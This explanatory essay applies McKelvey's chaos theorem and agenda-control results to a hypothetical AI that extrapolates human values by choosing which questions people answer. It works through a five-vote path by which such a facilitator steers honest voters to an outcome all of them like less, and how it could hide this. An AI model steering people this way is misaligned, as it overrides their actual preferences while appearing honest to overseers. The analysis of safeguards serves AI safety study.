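# Agenda control and McKelvey's chaos theorem as a model of an AI's power over extrapolated values

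## An AI that extrapolates values by asking questions

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a group of voters compares, and in what order. A 1976 theorem by the political scientist Richard McKelvey implies that whoever controls the agenda can usually reach almost any outcome when the options differ in two or more respects and voters choose between them two at a time by majority vote.

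Political scientists developed this theory for committees and legislatures. It may also apply to a kind of AI that nobody has yet built, which would work out what people would value if they knew more and reflected longer, and would then act on the result. Such an AI would need answers to many value questions, from real or simulated people, and it might well choose the questions itself.

### Specifying a procedure instead of the values

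A designer can try to write down a powerful AI's goals, but any short list will leave things out or get things wrong, and the AI will pursue the list as written. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even a careful list would reflect the limits of its time. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have asked for glorious deaths in battle if they had set the goals.

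Indirect normativity is the attempt to do without the list. The designer specifies a procedure for finding the values and leaves the AI to carry it out. Following Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, one can put the idea in a single line, where *w* is a possible world and *U* its value:

*U(w)* = the verdict I would reach on *w* after reflecting under ideal conditions.

Someone has to specify the ideal conditions, even though nobody has to know *U* in advance. The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify one such procedure exactly. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

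The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He uses "volition" to mean what a person wants in a deeper sense than the decision they make. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but does not help him, since he would have asked for box B had he known.

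Extrapolation means working out what people would value if they knew more and reflected longer. Yudkowsky would have the AI go further and model people as they would be if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together. He acknowledges that the extrapolated wishes may be far from people's present ones, and he calls this gap "distance". At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it, but at long distance the present-day person would find it incomprehensible.

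The word "coherent" adds a condition. People's extrapolated wishes have to agree before the AI acts on them. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it, and he wants it to be easier to block than to create. The bar also moves with the action. Steering humanity into one narrow future takes more consensus than steering it away from one. Where the course of humanity is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait. If the whole exercise turns out too chaotic, it should not guess, and should call a programmer or shut itself down. (Within days of writing this, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about coherence to auxiliary ones that might or might not appear in the first version. He had come to worry that a built-in demand for compromise would be almost impossible to remove later.)

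In Arbital's later, plainer version, the AI still acts to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. Neither text equates agreement with a bare majority, which affects how far any theory of majority voting can apply.

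Researchers still discuss the proposal, but often depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) also replaces people's actual choices with an idealized target, but objects that the proposal requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper would instead hold an AI to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever an extrapolation might recommend.

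### Why someone has to choose the questions

Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has a display on the back of their neck that shows their volition, so the AI has to construct it. One natural way to picture this is as a long series of questions. The AI that runs the extrapolation and asks the questions is then a *facilitator*. The *voters* are whatever gives the answers that count, which could be living people, simulated people, or competing considerations within a single mind.

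The facilitator could sometimes avoid having to choose which questions to ask by asking everything at once. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One sensible way to help this person is to offer all three toppings together and see which one they take.

That works for three toppings. But if possible futures differ in just ten yes-or-no matters, such as whether people may copy their own minds or whether anyone may still die of old age, there are 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs to compare. With thirty matters, there are more than a billion outcomes. Many value questions are also matters of degree, like how much weight to give animals, which makes the list of outcomes endless. A fast AI could simulate an enormous number of answers, but it could not present an endless list to any voter who still resembled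 a human being, so it has to select which outcomes to show.

It also has to put the selection in some order, and Yudkowsky's proposal specifies part of that order. His AI would settle whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before asking what Fred's volition wants. Yudkowsky also doubts that there is a grand theory of value for people to discover, and expects them to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". People make decisions one after another, so an extrapolation that imitates them will also have to take decisions in some sequence. He grants that the programmers' starting point may have a huge effect, and that different reasonable starting points may settle into different final definitions of volition.

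The facilitator's designers or a human panel could write the questions beforehand, instead of leaving the choice to the facilitator. However the questions are chosen, the choice can decide the result under some ways of counting answers.

### A cycle among three options

The simplest way of counting is the *pairwise majority vote*. Voters compare two options, and the one that more of them prefer goes through. If more voters prefer x to y than y to x, then x *beats* y. The *agenda* is the set of questions or options put to the voters, together with their order, and the *agenda setter* is whoever chooses it, human or AI. The *default* is the option that stands unless a new proposal beats it. In what follows the voters are *sincere*, meaning that in each pair they choose the option they prefer without regard to later votes. (A voter who looks ahead can sometimes do better.)

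Suppose three people, Ada, Bo and Cem, must decide what a future civilization should do with the lifeless planets within its reach. It can settle them, reserve them for research, or leave them untouched.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | settle | study | preserve |
| Bo | study | preserve | settle |
| Cem | preserve | settle | study |

Each of these rankings is coherent. Cem, for instance, cares most about untouched planets, but thinks that if people are going to disturb them anyway, they may as well live there. Together, though, the rankings produce a *majority cycle*: Ada and Cem prefer settling to studying, Ada and Bo prefer studying to preserving, and Bo and Cem prefer preserving to settling. Whichever option the group adopts, two of its three members would rather have one of the others.

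An agenda hides the circle by cutting it somewhere. Two options meet first, and the winner meets the third.

| First vote | Winner | Option that enters last | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| study against preserve | study | settle | settle |
| preserve against settle | preserve | study | study |
| settle against study | settle | preserve | preserve |

The option that enters last wins, because each option in the cycle loses to exactly one other, and the first vote always removes the one that would beat the last entrant. Settlement loses only to preservation, so an agenda setter who favors settlement holds it back until studying has defeated preservation.

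In the first row, with preservation as the default, the facilitator proposes studying the planets, and a majority agrees. It then proposes settling them, and a majority agrees again. The group has now chosen settlement through two honest votes, although two of its three members prefer preservation. A third vote, between settlement and preservation, would return the group to preservation, so the power to set the agenda includes the power to decide when voting stops.

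All of this depends on the cycle. If Cem's second choice were studying instead of settling, studying would beat both other options. An option that beats every other in a pairwise vote is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who analyzed these cycles. If people vote sincerely, a Condorcet winner on the agenda wins in any order, because it wins every vote it enters. The agenda setter could still keep it off the agenda, but could no longer defeat it by changing the order of the votes.

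Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of those, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. If a very large number of voters ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur close to 9 percent of the time. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows. In simulations where 25 voters ranked ten options at random, nearly half the cases had no Condorcet winner. Real voters do not rank at random, and cycles are rare in large elections, though a 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat produced one among its three leading candidates.

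Those numbers suggest that cases like Ada, Bo and Cem's are unusual when there are only a handful of candidates. An extrapolating AI would instead be choosing from a *value space*, whose points are possible value outcomes and whose dimensions are the ways those outcomes differ. One dimension might be how much risk a society accepts for faster progress, and another how much weight it gives animals' interests relative to people's. Every combination of the two is a separate option. McKelvey's theorem is about this kind of space, where cycles are the normal case.

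### Agenda power and persuasion

Ada, Bo and Cem kept the same rankings under all three agendas and answered every question truthfully. The agenda setter told them nothing false and only chose which options they compared with each other.

Agenda power differs from persuasion, which works by changing what people believe or want. William Riker, a political scientist who studied both, coined "heresthetic" for winning by arranging the structure of a decision. *Comment*, a scholarly response to his essay on the ratification of the US Constitution, quotes his contrast between rhetoric, which is persuasion, and heresthetic, in which "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". In one case Riker studied with Evelyn Fink, the federalists kept ratification formally unconditional but informally promised later amendments. The promise changed what a vote for the unamended text meant, so nobody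 had to like the text any better. Agenda power is the part of heresthetic that concerns which alternatives people face and when.

The distinction matters for safeguards. Much of the worry about a powerful AI that deals with human values is that it might deceive or manipulate people. The floor in *Position* addresses part of that worry by requiring the AI to be honest even if it concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. But a facilitator could steer Ada, Bo and Cem to settlement and still pass an honesty check on every question it asked. It would be dishonest only if it then reported settlement as what the three of them want, without saying that a different order of questions would have produced a different answer. The floor's demand for predictable rules might help more if the rules fixed the agenda in advance, but then whoever wrote the rules would set the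 agenda.

Committee chairs have this power because committees vote on two options at a time, decide by majority, and mostly let the chair set the order of business. An AI extrapolating human values might do none of these things. It might require far more than a majority, or question simulated people whose every answer it can predict, which no chair can do. So it is unclear whether McKelvey's theorem describes what such an AI could do.

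## How a chain of majority votes can reach almost any outcome

McKelvey's theorem concerns voters who each have a favorite place in a value space, called their *ideal point*. In the simplest version, voters have *Euclidean preferences*, which means that they prefer whichever of two options is closer, in a straight line, to their ideal point. A voter's ideal point therefore determines their preference between any two options. This is a crude model of how people value things, but the main result also holds in much less crude models.

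Ada, Bo and Cem's votes formed a cycle only because of their particular combination of rankings. In a value space, whether majority votes cycle depends more on the number of dimensions than on the details of what anyone wants. With preferences like these, cycles never occur in one dimension, but in two or more they almost always occur and run through the whole space.

### Why one dimension is safe

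Suppose the only open question is how much extra risk a society should accept for faster progress, and three voters want 0, 3 and 10 units of risk. Option 3 beats every higher option because the voters at 0 and 3 prefer it, and it beats every lower option because the voters at 3 and 10 prefer it. So it is a Condorcet winner.

This is an instance of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) states it for an odd number of voters with *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that of two options on the same side of their ideal point, they prefer the nearer one. The median voter's ideal point then beats every other option. If preferences are also Euclidean, one option beats another exactly when the median voter prefers it. The group's preferences then cannot form a cycle, because the model assumes that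 no single voter's preferences do.

The agenda setter still has some influence over the outcome. If the default is 8, anything between −2 and 8 beats it, so a setter who dislikes risk could propose −1.9 and win. But every successful proposal has to be closer to the median, 3, than the option it replaces, so no sequence of votes can take the group further from the median than it started.

Schofield's *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (1984) gives a more general reason, which depends on how much the possible majorities overlap. A voting rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. If no voter has a veto, local cycles cannot occur when the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus two. With three voters, any two majorities share a member, but no voter belongs to all three two-person majorities. The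 Nakamura number is therefore three, so the absence of local cycles is guaranteed only in one dimension.

### Plott's condition for an unbeaten option

The voters now also decide how much more weight the society should give to animals' interests. Each pair of numbers below gives the extra risk, then the extra weight on animals. Zero means no change from today, and a negative number means less than today. Voter A, at (0, 0), wants no change. Voter B, at (4, 0), wants to accept much more risk but do nothing more for animals. Voter C, at (0, 4), wants to do much more for animals but accept no more risk.

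Suppose the default is (1, 1), a modest increase in both. A and B would rather do less for animals, A and C would rather take less risk, and B and C would accept a somewhat larger increase in both. Each pair is a majority, so any of these three changes could pass.

A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side of it. Each side of the triangle ABC, extended in both directions, is a median line. As Miller shows, an option that lies off a median line loses to the nearest point on that line. An unbeaten option would therefore have to lie on every median line. The three sides of a triangle have no point in common, so with these voters every option loses to some other option.

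In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out how voters' ideal points must be arranged for an unbeaten option to exist. Suppose the number of voters is odd, their preferences are Euclidean, and no two share an ideal point. Then an option is unbeaten if and only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through the option, on opposite sides of it.

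Plott's own version did not require Euclidean preferences. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, list what he assumed: a finite number of voters, differentiable utility functions, and at most one voter whose ideal point is the option in question, *x\**. Under those assumptions *x\** is a local equilibrium, meaning that no nearby option beats it, if and only if one can pair the remaining voters so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions:

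∇*U*ᵢ(*x\**) = −*k* ∇*U*ⱼ(*x\**), for some *k* > 0

Here ∇*U*ᵢ(*x\**) is the direction in which voter *i*'s satisfaction rises fastest from *x\**.

The assumption about shared ideal points matters. In one of their examples, two of five voters have their ideal point at *x\** and the other three surround it without symmetry, but *x\** is still unbeaten. The two voters at *x\** oppose every change, so a proposal would need the votes of all three others, and no move in any direction would benefit all three.

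McKelvey and colleagues also extended the condition to populations large enough to treat as a continuous distribution of voters. For every cone of directions from *x\**, the share of voters who want to move into the cone has to equal the share who want to move into the opposite cone. They conclude that equilibria would be as rare in such populations as in small groups. Consulting billions of people would not by itself exempt an AI from the condition, although the number of votes an agenda setter needs does depend on how close the group is to symmetry.

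If A moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2), exactly halfway between B and C, A's ideal point becomes a Condorcet winner. A further shift to (1.99, 1.99) is enough to break the symmetry. The squared distance from both B and C to A's ideal point is now 8.0002, compared with 8 to (2, 2). If B and C act on that difference, (2, 2) beats A's ideal point. Every other option can be beaten too, because the three voters again form a triangle, though a very flat one. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, makes the same point by slightly shifting one of five voters.

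### McKelvey's theorem

One might hope that the damage would be local, with the group cycling among a few compromises near the middle. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved otherwise. Suppose that voters have Euclidean preferences over a space of two or more dimensions, that they decide by majority, and that no option is unbeaten. Then for any two options *x* and *y* there is a finite sequence

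*x* = θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ = *y*

in which each option beats the one before it. Since *x* and *y* can be any two points, there is also a sequence that leads back from *y* to *x*. Every point in the space therefore belongs to a single majority cycle.

An agenda setter who knows the sequence can propose θ₁ against the default, then θ₂ against θ₁, and so on, stopping at the option they want. That option may be terrible. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online introduction to the paper, quotes McKelvey's remark that the votes can end at any point, "even at Pareto dominated ones". An option is Pareto dominated if some other option would suit at least one voter better and no voter worse.

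### Building the path

When voters have Euclidean preferences, a ruler and a list of their ideal points are enough to construct the path. The method below comes from proofs in Miller and in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989).

1. Choose a median line that does not pass through the current option.
2. Go from the current option to the line at a right angle, and continue for the same distance on the other side. The point where this ends is the current option's reflection.
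3. Propose a point just short of the reflection.
4. Once the proposal has passed, start again from there with another median line.

The proposal passes because a voter whose ideal point lies on the line is equally far from the current option and its reflection, so a proposal just short of the reflection is slightly closer for that voter. For voters beyond the line, the improvement is larger. At most half of the ideal points lie on the near side, so with an odd number of voters, a majority are on the line or beyond it.

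Every voter on the line gains the same amount in squared distance. Suppose the current option is at distance *h* from the line, the proposal stops ε short of the reflection, and a voter's ideal point lies *s* units along the line from where the path crosses it. By Pythagoras, the voter's squared distance falls from *h*² + *s*² to (*h* − ε)² + *s*². The difference is ε(2*h* − ε), which is ε times the length of the step and does not depend on *s*.

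This shows that the setter can win votes, but the setter must also be able to use those votes to reach distant options. Let *c* be the center of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. At least three median lines are tangent to this circle, and wherever the current option is, it lies on the same side as *c* of at least one of them. If the setter reflects the current option through that line, the new option is further from *c*, because *c* is on the old option's side. The setter can repeat this step without limit.

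To reach a particular outcome, the setter first uses a series of votes to move past it, to an option so remote that a majority would prefer the intended outcome. The setter then proposes that outcome. Miller shows that this always works once the current option is far enough out, whatever direction the intended outcome lies in.

### Five votes that leave everyone worse off

In the earlier example of A, B and C, with (1, 1) as the default, the facilitator uses the sides of the triangle as median lines and places each proposal a little short of the reflection. For instance, reflecting (1, 1) across the line BC gives (3, 3), so the facilitator proposes (2.9, 2.9). The table gives the squared distance from each option to each voter's ideal point. A smaller number means the voter likes the option better.

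| Option | A (0, 0) | B (4, 0) | C (0, 4) | Who prefers it to the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the default | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 16.82 | 9.62 | 9.62 | B and C |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 16.25 | 9.05 | 54.65 | A and B |
| (6.7, 1.0) | 45.89 | 8.29 | 53.89 | B and C |
| (−6.6, 1.0) | 44.56 | 113.36 | 52.56 | A and C |
| (2.9, 10.5) | 118.66 | 111.46 | 50.66 | B and C |

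Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three voters prefer the starting option to the final one. The ordinary distance between the outcome and each voter's ideal point grows from 1.4 to 10.9 units for A, from 3.2 to 10.6 for B, and from 3.2 to 7.1 for C.

B and C were each on the winning side in four of the five votes, yet both ended up further from what they wanted. In every vote the two winners moved between 0.05 and 0.13 units closer to what they wanted, while the loser moved between 2.7 and 7.8 units further away. The outcome of a majority vote depends only on how many people prefer an option, not on how much they prefer it. B's four gains combined were far smaller than B's loss in the fourth vote.

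The later options also go beyond what any of the three voters wanted. After the fourth vote, the society has given up much progress in exchange for safety, though none of them wanted less risk than today. After the fifth, it gives animals 10.5 units of extra weight, though C, who cares about them most, wanted 4. The distance from the center of the triangle, at about (1.2, 1.2), has grown with every vote, from 0.2 at the start to 2.4, 4.3, 5.5, 7.8 and 9.5.

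Suppose the facilitator's real goal is (−5, −1), which means much less risk than today and slightly less concern for animals. That proposal would lose to the original default by three votes to none. But if the facilitator offers it as a sixth proposal, against (2.9, 10.5), it wins unanimously. The squared distances fall from 118.66 to 26 for A, from 111.46 to 82 for B, and from 50.66 to 50 for C. An observer who saw only the last vote would think the group had reached a consensus.

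### Other preferences, and paths without jumps

Real voters may have non-Euclidean preferences. A voter might care far more about one dimension than another, or might care about animals only if progress is fast. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that each voter's preferences have a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under those conditions, the cycle generally covers virtually the whole space, and a majority path links almost any two points. Exceptions must meet what McKelvey calls extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's boundary. Similar results hold for any voting rule based on a strong simple game, meaning that however the voters split into two camps, exactly one camp can decide. Voters may therefore have unequal weights, as long as ties are impossible.

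Reflection no longer works with these more general preferences, so the setter needs another way to find the path. *Constructing Majority Paths Between Arbitrary Points* shows that in three or more dimensions the setter can split the search into a series of smaller convex programs, which are optimization problems that standard methods can solve. That result covers quasi-concave preferences, for which any mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two. A committee chair would be unlikely to attempt this during a meeting, but it would be routine for an AI with a model of the voters.

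The political scientist Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978, and many writers join the two as the "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", though Miller complains that people often conflate the two results. Schofield assumed smooth preferences and asked when a majority would support movement along a continuous path. The five-vote path depends on jumping across median lines. If the facilitator could only move continuously from (1, 1) toward the line BC, B and C would support the movement only until it reached the line, where they want to move in opposite directions. In two dimensions, this essentially confines a continuous path to the Pareto set, which here is the triangle and its interior.

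More dimensions loosen the restriction. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that for almost all smooth preferences and an odd number of voters, every option loses to some other option in two or more dimensions. In three dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and a majority path connects any two points within the same region. In four or more, there is only one region. With an even number of voters, each of these thresholds is one dimension higher.

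Some of the mathematics behind these thresholds turned out to be wrong. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs about the critical dimensions were incorrect, and derived the dimensions that their approach really implied. Saari then settled the question for every rule under which a proposal needs at least *q* of *n* votes. An unbeaten option that is also some voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences if and only if the number of dimensions is at most

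2*q* − *n*

For simple majority voting this comes to one dimension when *n* is odd and two when *n* is even, in agreement with Schofield's thresholds. The even case is easy to picture. Put four voters at the corners of a four-sided figure, and require three votes for any change. The point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, and if one of the voters shifts a little, the diagonals still cross somewhere. (That point is nobody's ideal point. Saari has a separate formula for such cases.)

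The corrections matter when a proposal needs far more than a majority to pass. With 35 voters and 30 votes needed to pass, the bound in McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* implied that unbeaten options would almost always vanish in 26 or more dimensions. By Saari's formula, they can still survive in 26. The corrections don't affect the 1976 theorem for Euclidean preferences or the path through the triangle, which anyone can check by hand.

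### What the agenda setter needs

McKelvey's agenda setter is in an unusually strong position. Feld and colleagues list the assumptions, most of which McKelvey himself had pointed out:

- The agenda setter knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters act on any difference between two options, however small.
- Voters are sincere. They may have no choice, if each proposal appears only after the previous vote, or they may know the whole agenda and simply not plan ahead or collude.
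- The agenda setter decides the order of voting, and does not have to save the default for last.
- The agenda setter may add as many options as they like, and may make them as different from one another as they like.

The path through the triangle uses all five, including knowledge of the voters' preferences. If B's ideal point were (3.8, 0) instead of (4, 0), B would vote against (2.9, 2.9), and the default would remain in place. A setter who was unsure of B's ideal point could stop further short of the reflection, at (2.5, 2.5) for example, which would make the step shorter but the vote safer. Human chairs rarely know anyone's preferences to within 5%. An AI that could simulate the voters might, and it could test each question before putting it to a vote.

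The voters' sensitivity to small gains is harder to judge. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, studied voters who accept a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point by more than some fixed amount. If that amount is more than twice the radius of the yolk, cycles disappear, and every sequence of votes ends after a limited number of steps at an option that no proposal can defeat. For A, B and C, this threshold is about 2.3 units, over half the distance between A's ideal point and B's, so they would have to reject some large improvements. A much smaller threshold would block the exact path in the table, where the gains are around a tenth of a unit, but the facilitator could respond by taking shorter steps.

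Requiring each proposal to differ substantially from the last is a much weaker safeguard. Every step in the table is already more than two and a half units long. Tovey gives an example with three voters in which three options can be arbitrarily far apart and still form a cycle.

This result depends heavily on the order of voting. As Feld and colleagues note, parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally put the default to the vote last, so the winner of the earlier votes still has to beat it. Under that rule, (2.9, 10.5) would meet (1, 1) in the final round and lose unanimously. The facilitator could then get only what it could have won in a single vote against the default. Sincere voting matters just as much, since voters who foresaw the later proposals might reject the first one.

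### What does not follow from the theorem

McKelvey proved that a path with a finite number of steps exists, but he did not show that the number is small. Five votes were enough for three voters whose ideal points are far apart, but in other groups the agenda setter might need thousands. Some outcomes also take many more votes to reach than others.

A cycle through the whole space means only that a suitable series of proposals could lead anywhere. How likely such a series is depends on who makes the proposals and why, so majority voting need not produce chaos when nobody controls the agenda. In the triangle, A, B or C could return the group to the default after any vote except the first by proposing (1, 1) again. That option loses to (2.9, 2.9) but beats every later option on the path, so the facilitator's plan works only if none of the voters can make proposals. "Anything can happen" nevertheless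 became a common summary of these theorems, and *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) reports that some scholars thought the results ruled out a science of politics altogether.

Miller observes that actual voting bodies seem quite predictable and stable, and thinks the label "chaotic" is exaggerated. Feld and colleagues think the theorems matter most for processes without competition, such as those where a single agent controls the agenda. An AI would have that kind of control if it alone decided what to ask and when to stop asking.

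## How many questions it takes and which outcomes are hard to reach

The number of votes an agenda setter needs to reach an outcome depends mainly on the radius of the yolk. Feld and colleagues calculated how far an agenda setter can move sincere voters in a given number of votes. They found that the setter can easily move a group toward the middle of its ideal points whatever the size of the yolk, but can move it outward only slowly if the yolk is small.

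### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center marks the middle of the group, in the sense of a median rather than an average, and its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a Condorcet winner.

For voters A, B and C, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, which touches all three sides. Every other median line runs through one corner and cuts the opposite side, so it crosses the circle. The center is at about (1.17, 1.17), and the radius r is also about 1.17.

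### At most 2r further out per vote

With an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences, a winning proposal is never more than 2r further from the center than the option it replaces. To see why, suppose the current option is at distance *d* from the center, the proposal is at distance *D*, and the two are *t* apart. The halfway line crosses the segment between them at its midpoint, at right angles, and voters on the proposal's side of it prefer the proposal. If the proposal wins, the median line parallel to the halfway line cannot lie on the current option's side.

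That median line meets the yolk, so the center is within r of it. The center can therefore be at most r over on the current option's side of the halfway line, and Pythagoras gives

*D*² − *d*² ≤ 2r*t*

The step cannot be longer than *D* + *d*, the length of a detour through the center. Putting *D* + *d* in place of *t* and dividing both sides by it leaves

*D* − *d* ≤ 2r

Applying this once for each vote shows that *k* votes can move the outcome at most 2*k*r further out. (If the default has to enter the voting last, the limit is 2r however long the agenda is. If voters foresee the later votes on a fixed agenda, it is 4r.)

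In the triangle, 2r is about 2.34. The facilitator's five votes moved the group from 0.24 to 9.49 units from the center, and the largest single gain was 2.24. No agenda could have covered that distance in fewer than four votes, so the facilitator used at most one more vote than necessary.

The setter often needs more votes than suggested by the formula, which uses only the size of the yolk and ignores where the voters are. In an example from Feld and colleagues, three voters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the default at the center. Reaching an outcome slightly less than 4r away takes at least three votes, though the formula suggests two might be enough.

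### Two votes are enough to move inward

Moving toward the center is much easier. Any option loses to every option more than 2r closer to the center, so if the default is more than 2r from the center, the setter can reach the center in one vote. Any outcome even slightly closer to the center than the default takes at most two votes.

The two-vote result depends on covering. One option *covers* another if it beats the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. Feld and colleagues prove that an option can cover only options further from the center. Roughly, this is because the rivals that beat an option extend, in each direction, twice as far from it as the median line on that side, so some rivals that beat a less central option always fail to beat a more central one. If the setter's target is closer to the center than the default, the default therefore does not cover it. Either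 the target beats the default directly, or some third option beats the default and loses to the target.

Suppose the default in the triangle is (1, 1) and the facilitator wants (1.2, 1), which is slightly closer to the center. If the facilitator proposed it directly, A and C would vote it down. But the facilitator can first propose (2.9, 2.9), which beats the default with the votes of B and C, and then propose (1.2, 1), which beats (2.9, 2.9) with the votes of A and B.

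This gives the agenda setter a great deal of power when the default is bad. Suppose the default were (5, 5), with far more risk and far more weight on animals than anyone wants. Each voter's ideal point would beat it in a single vote, so the facilitator could pick whichever of A, B or C it preferred and propose exactly what that voter wanted, and a majority would approve.

With an even number of voters, an unbeaten option may only tie with some alternatives. For example, if four voters' ideal points are the corners of a square, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, but it ties two to two with an option slightly closer to two neighboring corners. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that a finite chain of sincere majority votes can still reach such a point from anywhere in the space. They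 assume Euclidean preferences, a single unbeaten point that is nobody's ideal point, and no three ideal points on one line.

Their result applies only when the group can move through a whole space of options. Fiorina and Shepsle describe four voters choosing from a list of five options, where the only unbeaten option ties with each of the other four. The group ends up with that option only if it was the default. A facilitator that narrows a value space to a short list could therefore make a stable outcome unreachable, even if that outcome is still on the list.

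### Extreme outcomes need wild swings

Dividing the inequality *D*² − *d*² ≤ 2r*t* by *D* + *d* shows that the gain from one vote, *D* − *d*, is at most 2r multiplied by *t*/(*D* + *d*). To move outward quickly, gaining nearly 2r per vote, the setter needs steps almost as long as *D* + *d*, so each proposal has to lie almost directly opposite the current option, on the far side of the yolk.

Proposals that go further outward in the same direction fail. When the current option is 2r from the center, no proposal within 60 degrees of straight outward can win, however near or far it is. At 10r, the blocked range widens to 84 degrees on either side.

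The path through the triangle zigzags like this. The fourth vote alone changed the extra risk from 6.7 to −6.6. In total, the outcome moved about 40 units and ended 9.2 units further from the center than it started.

Swings like these are hard to hide. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, points out that anyone who noticed the outcomes spiraling outward could put a central option back on the agenda. If a facilitator were questioning simulated people, perhaps nobody else could make proposals, but an auditor who read the voting record afterward would still find the swings.

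A limit on the length of each step makes outward movement much slower. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect for a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6:

| Current distance from the center | Furthest distance after one more vote | Possible outward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 7.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 15.40 | 0.40 |
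| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

These figures follow from the same inequality. With r = 1 and *t* no greater than 6, *D*² can exceed *d*² by at most 12 in one vote, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of votes. Getting from 2 to 30 takes at least 75 votes under the limit, compared with 14 without it, and getting from 2 to 60 takes at least 300, compared with 29. Feld and colleagues suspected that in two dimensions such a limit would eventually stop outward movement, but did not try to prove it. The limit hardly affects inward movement, which takes more votes only because each step is shorter.

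A minimum step can instead protect options near the center. Feld and Grofman's *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"* considers a rule requiring every proposal to differ from the current option by at least some distance *m*. If *m* is more than 2r, no permitted proposal can beat an option within *m*/2 − r of the center. In the triangle, a minimum of 3 units would protect everything within 0.33 of the center, including the default at (1, 1). A minimum of 2.6 would protect only a circle of radius 0.13, and the facilitator could follow the five-vote path unchanged. The rule gives no such protection to options outside the circle, so it works only if the group is already near the center when voting starts.

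### How large the yolk is

All these limits are multiples of r, so how much they matter in practice depends on how large r is compared with the spread of the voters' ideal points.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, prove that in two dimensions r is at most half the radius of any circle that contains all the ideal points. It reaches that maximum only if the voters sit at the three corners of an equilateral triangle, with one or more at each corner. For A, B and C, the maximum is 1.41 and r is 1.17, so they are close to the worst case. The same paper shows that in two dimensions fewer than a quarter of the ideal points can lie inside the yolk. That limit rises to a third in three dimensions and approaches a half as the number of dimensions grows.

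Large groups can be much closer to having a Condorcet winner than small ones. Miller reports simulations that draw voters' ideal points at random from a uniform or normal distribution. The expected radius starts to fall above about a dozen voters, and with several hundred it is about a quarter of its value for most small groups. After that it appears to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, as sampling error does, so quadrupling the number of voters halves the radius.

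If that rule held for eight billion people, r would be about 4,000 times smaller than for 435. An outcome that took at least ten votes to reach among 435 voters would then take at least 40,000. No committee would hold that many votes, but a computer might put that many questions to simulated people. The setter would also need much more accurate information, because misjudging the position of a median line by r shifts the calculated reflection by 2r, which is the most the setter could gain from the vote. A facilitator could avoid some of this difficulty by questioning a random sample of people, because a small sample's yolk is usually larger than the whole population's.

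*The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* (Tovey 1990) shows that the yolk's radius r tends to zero as the number of voters grows, if the voters are random draws from a strictly centered population. A population is strictly centered if there is a point such that every line missing that point has less than half the population on the line or on its far side. For 600 voters drawn uniformly at random from a square with sides of length 1, the probability that r exceeds 0.2 is below 0.000064. Tovey calls this bound loose, and for 100 voters it is too weak to be useful.

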